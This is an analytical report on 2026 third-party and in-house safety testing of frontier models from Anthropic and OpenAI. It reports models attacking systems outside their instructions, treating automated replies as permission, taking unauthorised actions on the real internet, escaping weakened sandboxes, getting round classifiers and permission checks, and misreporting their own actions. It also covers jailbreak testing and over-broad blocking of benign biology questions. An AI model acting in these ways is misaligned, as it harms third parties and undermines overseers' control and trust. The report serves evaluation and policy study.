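AISI also tests whether models stay within their instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a simulation published in September 2026, in which AISI gave models a security test and checked whether they attacked software outside the test's scope. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that other people will install. GPT-5.5 never completed such an attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra in 29.2%. OpenAI's filters against cyber misuse were off.

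AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope. GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked other systems. It often asked for permission first and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that would produce 29.2% and 6.3% is 48, with 14 and 3 completed attacks. The Wilson intervals would then be 18–43% and 2–17%, so the difference is probably real. But the percentages include only completed attacks, so they reflect both propensity and capability. GPT-5.5 may have been less inclined to attack or less able to finish. Counting attempted attacks would separate the two better.

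AISI says the main limitation is that the models may have detected signs of a simulation and changed their behaviour in response. They might have been more likely to attack if they concluded that nothing was real, or more careful if they suspected a test of their behaviour.

One of AISI's own tests went wrong and produced some evidence from outside a simulation. AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with several models that had access to the internet. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The agents' instructions had not stated how they could use the internet, and OpenAI reports that this may have contributed to the incident.

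These runs show that models can exceed their instructions on the real internet. The rate of about 8% isn't comparable with the 29.2% because the models, tasks and instructions differed. The incident also shows that outside testing can cause harm, especially when testers remove a model's safeguards to measure its full capability. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off.

### Who gets access, and on what terms

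Outside testers need the developer's cooperation to examine a model before release. The US government's main tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic already had agreements, which CAISI renegotiated.

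The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release, and in classified settings if necessary. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

The White House finished a separate framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August 2026, following an executive order of 2 June. The government invites developers to take part but cannot compel them (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). In Britain, AISI's access also depends on voluntary agreements. Its agreement with Microsoft covers dangerous capabilities, the effectiveness of safeguards and how chatbots interact with people in sensitive situations, according to Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center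 for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*.

In November, OpenAI named four outside assessors that would get access to its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what each will examine:

| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it |
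| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests after training miss |
| Goodfire | Models during training, to help with debugging and alignment |

Alignment here means whether a model does what it should, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. Depending on the work, assessors can see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. This is much broader than testing a finished model shortly before its release. Assessors who can examine earlier checkpoints and the training data may learn why a model behaves as it does, which test answers alone seldom show.

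### What outsiders add to a developer's own tests

Government testers know things that developers don't, particularly about weapons and the methods of hostile states, and Microsoft gives this as its reason for working with them. Outsiders can also find ordinary mistakes that a company has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws that year in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI first thought that an attacker could not use the flaws, but then combined them with an attack that tricked the AI itself and got past the product's protections about half the time.

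An institute with access to several companies' models can also compare them under the same conditions. AISI tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on the same network with the same token budget. Neither company could easily do this with a rival's unreleased model.

But the institutes have very little time for testing. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, Diario TI reports, and OpenAI released the model in the middle of the month. Twelve runs at the median length add up to about 185 hours, nearly twice the 96 hours in four days, so AISI must have run several at once. Running tests in parallel works when they are automated, because they only need more computers. It helps much less when researchers have to read the results and adjust their methods, and tests of propensity depend heavily on such work.

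A company that funds and chooses its own assessors might prefer lenient ones, and assessors who want to be invited back have a reason not to offend it. NPR reports many questions about the field's independence. The chip export rule creates the same conflict of interest, although it bars the laboratory from owning a stake in the exporter. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is particularly ambiguous because it works primarily for OpenAI's own researchers but will also publish its findings. Public funding means that AISI and CAISI don't depend on developers' money, but it exposes them to political pressure. The renegotiated CAISI agreements, for instance, reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI plan.

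Confidentiality makes such influence harder to detect. Outsiders can't check an evaluation that CAISI conducts in a classified setting, or learn whether the developer changed anything in response. Some secrecy is necessary, since published tasks can end up in training data and details of an attack can help criminals. Testers could still publish how long they had, which checkpoint they tested, how many runs they made and what they were not allowed to examine. This would help readers judge how far to trust a test that found no problems, without helping attackers.

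The most serious weakness is that a voluntary tester cannot stop a release. AISI measured GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks before the public had the model, but OpenAI decided whether to release it, and the public learned the result weeks after the launch. The release was not necessarily a mistake, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block such attacks. But OpenAI itself judged those safeguards sufficient, and it had a commercial interest in releasing the model.

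Some laws give outsiders more power. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests. The Act's code of practice commits signatories to using independent external evaluators, with exceptions such as models similar to ones already judged safe. The European Commission can request access to a model, fine its developer and, if necessary, restrict the model or remove it from the market. Illinois law also imposes testing or audit duties on developers.

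Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed going further on 30 November 2026. Barkha Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that he wants government agencies or licensed third parties to conduct mandatory tests, and regulators to have the power to block a model's release and even its training or use inside the company. The developer would no longer have the final say over the risk, and the quality of the tests would matter far more, because an error could keep a useful model off the market or give a dangerous one a regulator's approval. A regulator would have to decide in advance how many runs to require, how to score cheating and what to do with a result such as 3 of 10, where the true rate could be 11% or 60%.

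## Claude Fable and Claude Mythos: one model in two deployment categories

For now, developers decide for themselves how widely to release a model. Anthropic offers its most capable model under two names, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, which run on the same weights. Anyone can use Fable, which has extra safeguards that block many requests about biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards and is only for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic chooses the safeguards under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it wrote and can change.

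### Where a blocked request goes

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Programs called classifiers flag suspicious requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user gets a notice. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Within days of the launch, Anthropic also began sending requests about developing frontier language models to an Opus model.

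Most people whose sessions are flagged probably mean no harm. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers flagged 5% of all sessions, at least 499 of every 500 flagged sessions would be innocent. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions triggered the fallback and that he could not ask Fable about its own system card. He still thought the trade-off worthwhile, because without Fable, users would realistically have had Opus for every request, not Mythos.

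Mythos 5 went first to cyber defenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme that Anthropic runs with the US government. The programme had about 200 partners in June. Other organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research can now apply through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Any company with a Claude Enterprise subscription can use Mythos without this vetting inside Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses and suggests fixes.

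Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, dated 1 September, describes a two-stage cyber safeguard. A probe screens all traffic for signs of hacking by monitoring the model's activations, the numbers its processing units pass to one another. If the probe finds any, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the two results together determine whether it is blocked. The classifiers fired so consistently during cyber tests that Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, so Anthropic reports cyber results only for Mythos.

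Fable's grade therefore depends on the classifiers' hit rate, and anyone who gets past them has the abilities of Mythos. Testers spent more than 1,000 hours on version 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards across many requests. The 3/n rule can't turn those hours into an upper bound, because the testers chose their attacks rather than drawing them at random from those that criminals will try. For version 5.1, Anthropic calls jailbreaking "extremely difficult, though not impossible". It has since built an automated system that attacks its biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October, by the company's own judgment, this system met the goal of finding at least as much as all the participants in its bug bounties, which reward people for reporting jailbreaks.

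Version 5.2 followed on 9 November. Blocked biology requests now go to the newer Opus 5, while blocked cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* reports that in early testing Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with cybersecurity blocks down by 60% and biology blocks by 40%. If those two subjects accounted for all the blocks, about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

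The shared weights also reduce the testing needed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports tests of Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving users, and infers that Fable 5 would behave similarly. That inference is reasonable for the answers Fable generates itself, but the Mythos tests don't cover the answers to blocked requests, which come from a different model.

### The two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

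A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it. The weapon can be a known one, but it must be capable of causing catastrophic damage.

CB-2 covers new weapons, for which scarce expertise is currently the main obstacle. A model reaches this threshold if its help would let a well-resourced team do from start to finish what would otherwise require one of a few world-leading specialists.

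Anthropic tests both abilities indirectly, since nobody can ask volunteers to make a weapon. It combines automated tests of single skills with exercises in which people work with the model on plans and designs. To avoid refusals, Anthropic ran the expert exercises and the CB-1 tests largely on an earlier "helpful-only" checkpoint with the harmlessness safeguards removed. This version still occasionally refused or underperformed, but Anthropic believes this made no significant difference.

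### Tests with numerical benchmarks

For most of the automated tests, Anthropic had set a score that it would consider notable:

| Test | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
| DNA designs that evade screening | All 10 pathogens by at least one method | 1 of 10 |
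| RNA prediction and design | Better than 75% of human participants | Reached |
| Assembly of virus shells | Better than a protein model | Reached |

The first four tests relate to CB-1. In the long tasks, the model plans how to acquire a pathogen from start to finish. In the DNA test, it designs fragments meant to get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic intends to drop the DNA test because the automatic grader may pass designs that would not work and reject some that would. A score on this test, whether good or poor, is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

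Anthropic concludes from these results that the model "may cross" CB-1, and treats it as if it does. In the summary at the front of the system card, Anthropic states without qualification that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The same protections apply either way. They include the classifiers, controls on who can be exempt from them, and security against theft of the weights, since a thief would get the model without any classifiers.

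The other two tests relate to CB-2. Anthropic ran them with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, on the final version of the model. In the first, the model receives RNA sequences with scores from an undisclosed experiment. It must predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score as high as possible. Since 2018, Dyno has given the same task to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Each person had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had two hours and made eight attempts. On average, it beat at least 75% of the people at design and 90% at prediction, and one of its prediction attempts beat the best person.

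In the second test, the model estimates which of 1,000 modified proteins will still assemble into the shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Mythos 5.1, using reasoning alone, did better than a simple application of ESM-2, a model trained specifically on proteins. Dyno has never published the sequences, so memorization can't explain these results, unlike some scores on SWE-bench Verified.

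Anthropic treats both tests as early indicators. A model that fails them probably lacks a skill needed to design new biological agents, but a model that passes may still lack many others. Because Mythos 5.1 passed, the case for keeping it below CB-2 has to rest on the exercises with people instead of these tests.

### What the experts found

Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 to 4. A 0 means no help beyond textbooks and simple web searches, a 3 is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means rare insights that a world-leading expert could offer. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two of the chemists gave the model a 3, and a third chemist gave it a 0. No expert has yet given any model a 4.

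A rating of 4 nearly matches the definition of CB-2, so it is the closest thing to a fixed limit in the assessment. But only a few people gave ratings, and the chemists' disagreement suggests that results depend heavily on who uses the model and how. Anthropic has also not said how many ratings of 4 would be enough.

Another exercise tested more directly whether the model could replace specialists. Five teams, each made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded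 that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise.

This result seems to point towards CB-2, but five teams are too few to show much. If specialist knowledge made no difference, the two specialist teams would still take the top two places one time in ten. Even that ranking would have been weak evidence of a difference, so the lack of a clear difference is weak evidence that the model closes the gap. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it without the model, so this wasn't tested.

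Anthropic's STEM fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with the model's help. The model contributed much of the design and helped the fellows discard weak ideas. But the plans were only marginally feasible, with large gaps in laboratory procedure and practical organisation. The fellows found they needed their own knowledge of the subject to ask useful questions.

### From mixed results to "CB-1 but not CB-2"

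Anthropic based its decision on weaknesses that the experts had observed but did not quantify them. The model rarely came up with new ideas and tended to settle on the same design however people prompted it. It accepted the user's framing of a problem, and its plans were too optimistic until somebody challenged them. It almost never invented a reference, but it sometimes misrepresented what the cited work had found. Some of its doses and yields were guesses, and some of its plans ignored limits on staff and laboratory space. People who knew the subject caught such errors more often than people who did not, so the model still needed experts to check its work and had not replaced them.

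The argument is plausible, but the evidence is biased because the experts mostly used the helpful-only version, in which Anthropic suspects these weaknesses are somewhat more pronounced. Anthropic found similar faults in the finished model, so it says its confidence is only modestly lower. Better prompts and a better harness also reduced the faults, although the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. The definition of CB-2 assumes a well-resourced team, which could spend a long time improving its prompts and harness.

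Anthropic hedged by giving Mythos 5 and 5.1 stricter biology safeguards than the weaker Opus 5, even though it placed all three below CB-2. This in effect created an unnamed category between the two thresholds. It also makes a mistake in that placement less harmful, at least among Fable's users.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results of another 16-hour exercise for version 5.2, with one task on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths. Thirteen of 16 participants said they could not have finished the first task in time without the model, and 14 of 16 said the same of the second. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. The estimated time saved had nearly doubled, but no submission had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided against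 CB-2.

The blogger agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic has never said what result would have changed it. He also doubts that the method would give advance warning if somebody suddenly found a way around the model's weaknesses.

### Doubling the pace of AI research

The policy has another threshold for models that automate research, because very rapid progress in AI, weapons or energy could threaten international security. Anthropic's models would reach it if, for example, they could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five.

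The other way is for the pace of AI progress to double. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) gives the policy's definition, which requires one year to bring as much progress as two years would at the baseline rate. The comparison uses both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, so a doubling that came only from more staff or more chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic need only "observe or expect" all this.

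Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power. If the pace rose only with the square root of researchers' output, for example, their output would have to quadruple for the pace to double. Anthropic's staff estimated in April that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, while the company put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two. METR suspects that the staff's estimates were too high. But Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He starts from the company's report that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree with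 his conclusion.

Anthropic's main evidence that version 5.1 could not fully replace its staff came from employees who used the model every day. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how much of a task it had finished and ignored important instructions. Results from a test called CoBench support this view. The model receives a copy of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. The company no longer runs its older automated research tasks because recent models have passed the best human scores on many of them.

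Anthropic measures the pace of progress partly with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5 scored 159.5, with overlapping error margins. In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had caused a single upward jump and that progress had since continued at its old rate. In the system card for version 5.2, which thezvi quotes, Anthropic instead concludes that a change of slope now fits the scores better. The September data could not settle the matter because a jump and a steeper slope look alike when only a few models follow the change.

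The other internal measures are mostly secret. Zinner reports that in August Anthropic estimated the acceleration at less than a factor of two and was fairly confident that causes other than AI explained the faster progress of 2025. METR saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations were inclined to disagree.

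For version 5.2 the estimate was 1.88, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Anthropic recalculated it 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or more. It still decided that the model had not reached the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". When it was similarly unsure about CB-1, Anthropic had instead applied the stricter category.

One day later, on 10 November, Anthropic amended its prospectus, the document describing its business and risks to potential shareholders, to say that it had met the threshold after all. It said it based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

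Zinner notes that the two statements don't contradict each other, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research. The blogger, however, argues that an interval containing 2 should already have counted. He also thinks Anthropic may have deliberately weakened version 5.2 to stay below the limit. According to Help Net Security, the company did hold back some skills during training that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. It did so openly, and the blogger offers no evidence of the motive he suggests. It is at least as plausible that the company wanted to prevent customers from using the model to build rival systems.

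Deciding based on a forecast is well justified, because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time benchmark scores reveal it, and Anthropic admits that it has recognised an acceleration too late in the past. But outsiders cannot check the forecast. Anthropic has not said which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them, and it withheld some of the underlying figures, saying they could help other AI developers.

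Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical AI development inside the company, use AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and models, and improve its security and alignment testing. The policy also recommends stricter industry-wide measures, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

### How often the models left a sandbox

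All of these thresholds concern what models can do. Before releasing version 5.2, Anthropic also measured a propensity. It put its models in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from everything outside it, and deliberately weakened the sandbox so that leaving would be possible. Most of the more than 1,800 scenarios had no solution inside. Help Net Security gives the share of scenarios in which each model used login details or files from outside:

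| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

If each model attempted 1,800 independent scenarios once, the 95% Wilson interval for Mythos 5.2 would run from 2.4% to 4.0%. The test therefore can't distinguish it from Opus 5.5, but chance can't explain the drop from Mythos 5's 21%. That high figure is also consistent with Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in AISI's security challenge.

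The scenarios were built to give a model a reason to break out, so these percentages do not predict how often it will do so in normal use. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's work with Mythos 5.1, it caught the model getting around classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure mostly covers ordinary tasks that gave the model no reason to get around these controls, and it excludes anything the monitoring missed.

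It is also unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to real work, because version 5.2's output expressed suspicion of being tested more often than that of any other recent Claude model. Any remaining tendency to overstep is present in both Fable and Mythos, because classifiers that detect dangerous requests are not designed to stop a model from overstepping during harmless ones.

### From fixed levels to written arguments

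Until February 2026, the Responsible Scaling Policy had a ladder of AI Safety Levels. When a model reached a certain ability, Anthropic had to have the matching level's safeguards in place. Version 3.0 replaced the ladder with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is acceptable. thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that Anthropic also removed the thresholds for radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyber operations, although it still grades cyber abilities under a separate framework written to comply with laws in California and the EU. In return, Anthropic promised a public roadmap of safety goals and a comprehensive risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. By August, the thresholds had the form described above.

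In the most controversial change, Anthropic limited its promise not to release a model without adequate safeguards to times when it has a lead over its competitors. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". It also argues that it can't foresee every limit that will matter. The biology tests give this second argument some support. Mythos 5.1 passed five of the six benchmarks in the table above, and a rule based only on them might have put it in CB-2 while experts were still finding basic mistakes in its plans.

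Critics reply that Anthropic now both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. The blogger points out that a company can always convince itself if it wants to badly enough, and that the old levels were valuable because they constrained Anthropic. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi relates Nathan Calvin's similar criticism that the company abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop when it can't give enough assurance of safety. Dario Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including its aggressive biology filters, the delay of Mythos and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies.

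Amodei's list is evidence of good intentions, but it leaves open who checks the argument. In the first outside check, METR (2026) reviewed the February risk report's section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Much of the argument rested on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because its sample was small and its questions were coarse. The review of the August report was more specific because by then there was a number to dispute. METR could calculate 1.97 and compare it with 2, which nobody can do with "weak ideation". A fixed number still leaves room for judgment about the baseline and the error margin, but it lets outsiders show how close a decision was. Anthropic could get some of this benefit for CB-2 by stating before the next expert exercise which ratings would change its mind.

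Like OpenAI with its High and Critical levels, Google DeepMind grades its models by described abilities, which it calls critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research. Like Anthropic's policy, it has separate criteria for automating research and accelerating it, but its acceleration criterion requires progress "substantially" faster than in the past and gives no figure. The main difference is that DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each level. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks. Google judged that the model had not reached the level itself, but sped up its work on safeguards. Anthropic similarly tightened the biology safeguards on Mythos 5 before the model had reached CB-2, but it made that choice case by case rather than through a preset threshold.

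## GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra: one released with limits, one held back

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the highest cyber-risk grade in its safety policy and released the model with restrictions the same month. On 28 September news broke that the company had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model had behaved in tests.

### High and Critical capability

OpenAI grades its models under its Preparedness Framework, which it first published in December 2023. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists three areas in which the company tracks dangerous abilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open new ones.

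In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working on a larger scale. It might automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, for example, or the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two stricter conditions for Critical, and a model has to meet only one of them:

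- Without human intervention, it can find zero-days of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems and write working exploits for them. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about yet, and a hardened system is one with extra protection.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack from start to finish against hardened targets.

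OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk before the company deploys a model rated High. A model rated Critical needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it.

OpenAI can change these rules. Fortune (2025) reported that critics of the 2025 version objected to a line that lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

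### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, which it then called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests and expert opinion. It had graded earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, only High. Although the grade was still unsettled, OpenAI tightened security around Astra and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. Anthropic handled its uncertainty about CB-1 in much the same way.

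The firm grade came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence, some of which was inconclusive. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned about contamination. Even without contamination, the score would not have met the first condition for Critical, which requires a model to find unknown flaws.

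OpenAI then built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far fewer tokens. This was better evidence of skill, though these flaws were also already known. During the test, Astra also found two previously unknown flaws (zero-days), which it is unlikely to have memorised, and used them in an attack.

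The expert-led assessments came closest to the definition. Against a hardened browser, Astra built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a prepared file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

These results and the two zero-days seem to have decided the grade, but they don't fully match the wording of the threshold. A browser and an operating system are not obviously "many" critical systems. OpenAI also doesn't make clear how much the experts helped. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research, said that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), which is a weaker claim than "without human intervention". The published results also provide little evidence about the second condition, a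 whole attack from a broad goal. Irregular's tests that month supported a lower grade, but AISI's results in December, when Astra solved a hardened network in every run it finished, support OpenAI's choice.

The stricter grade was the safer choice when the case was in doubt. An unnecessary Critical grade wastes OpenAI's time and annoys some customers, but missing a necessary one could give anyone with an account an extremely capable hacking tool.

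### What the grade changed

The grade was only one reason Astra's development slowed in August. In July, during a cyber test, OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI responded to the break-in by pausing some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's. It held back some larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the largest on 28 August under stricter requirements.

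OpenAI trained the public version of Astra to refuse more requests for help with hacking. In tests with jailbreaks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real attempts are not independent, but if they were, someone who made ten attempts with an 8.5% chance each would succeed at least once 59% of the time. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals also has to get past separate classifiers. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

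A small group of testers got access to the advanced cyber functions first. OpenAI planned to extend this access to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. OpenAI's cyber results for Astra reflect this access, so they show more than a member of the public could do with the model. As with Fable and Mythos, customers can use different abilities of the same model depending on who they are.

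The safeguards can also stop legitimate work, and Axios notes that this includes work unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but the task ends if a company is using the model through its own software.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Before the release, OpenAI tested Astra's propensities as well as its abilities. It took the hardest tasks from the cyber test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and set up decoy targets in the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to bypass an automatic reviewer that had rejected one of its actions. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date.

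These clean results hold only for the conditions OpenAI tested. In AISI's simulation, a pre-release version of Astra did attack software outside its instructions.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it reported its own actions correctly. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* says that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done, which OpenAI describes as deceptive behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal*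 that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

GPT-6.1 Astra had also improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", giving up less often on difficult work. Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within bounds. Training that makes a model less lazy can also make it more likely to overstep.

The press reports, most of which rely on Jain's interview, give no scores, number of tests or pass mark, so outsiders can't judge how much worse the newer version was. Suppose each version had taken 200 tests, and the older one had overstepped in 6 and the newer one in 12. Even if the two versions were equally likely to overstep, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than one time in five. OpenAI may have had far stronger evidence than this.

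OpenAI said it would look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model for later versions of GPT-6. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November, may be a result of that work. A model other than GPT-6.1 Astra got around its network restrictions during training on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. That separate incident led OpenAI to pause work on its most capable models.

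### Restricting access or stopping a release

OpenAI released a model with a Critical grade and held back one that "didn't quite meet the bar". The two models have problems that call for different remedies. The first can find flaws in software, which is useful to both defenders and criminals, so OpenAI can reduce the danger by controlling who gets that ability. The second exceeds its instructions, and vetting customers does much less about that because the model will do it for honest customers too.

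OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, although it could have released the model with more monitoring. It already runs classifiers on Astra that stop actions a user may not have authorised, but it says such safeguards cannot replace good alignment as models become more capable. Users also find it harder to notice what the classifiers miss when a model misreports its actions. Holding the model back had relatively little downside, because customers already had its predecessor.

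The propensity standard was much less precise than the capability threshold. Critical has a published definition, which outsiders can compare with evidence such as Irregular's and AISI's results. None of the framework's three tracked areas covers a model that exceeds its instructions. The reports on GPT-6.1 Astra mention only a comparison with the previous version and an unspecified bar. Comparing versions is practical because both can take the same tests, but a model that oversteps slightly less than a badly behaved predecessor would pass that comparison.

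Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. The lack of a public standard strengthens this objection, because if OpenAI had released the model, nobody outside the company could have shown that the release broke a rule.

### Safety cases between stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out a more regular procedure. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI is building these reviews around safety cases, which the aviation and nuclear power industries already use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, about how risky something is.

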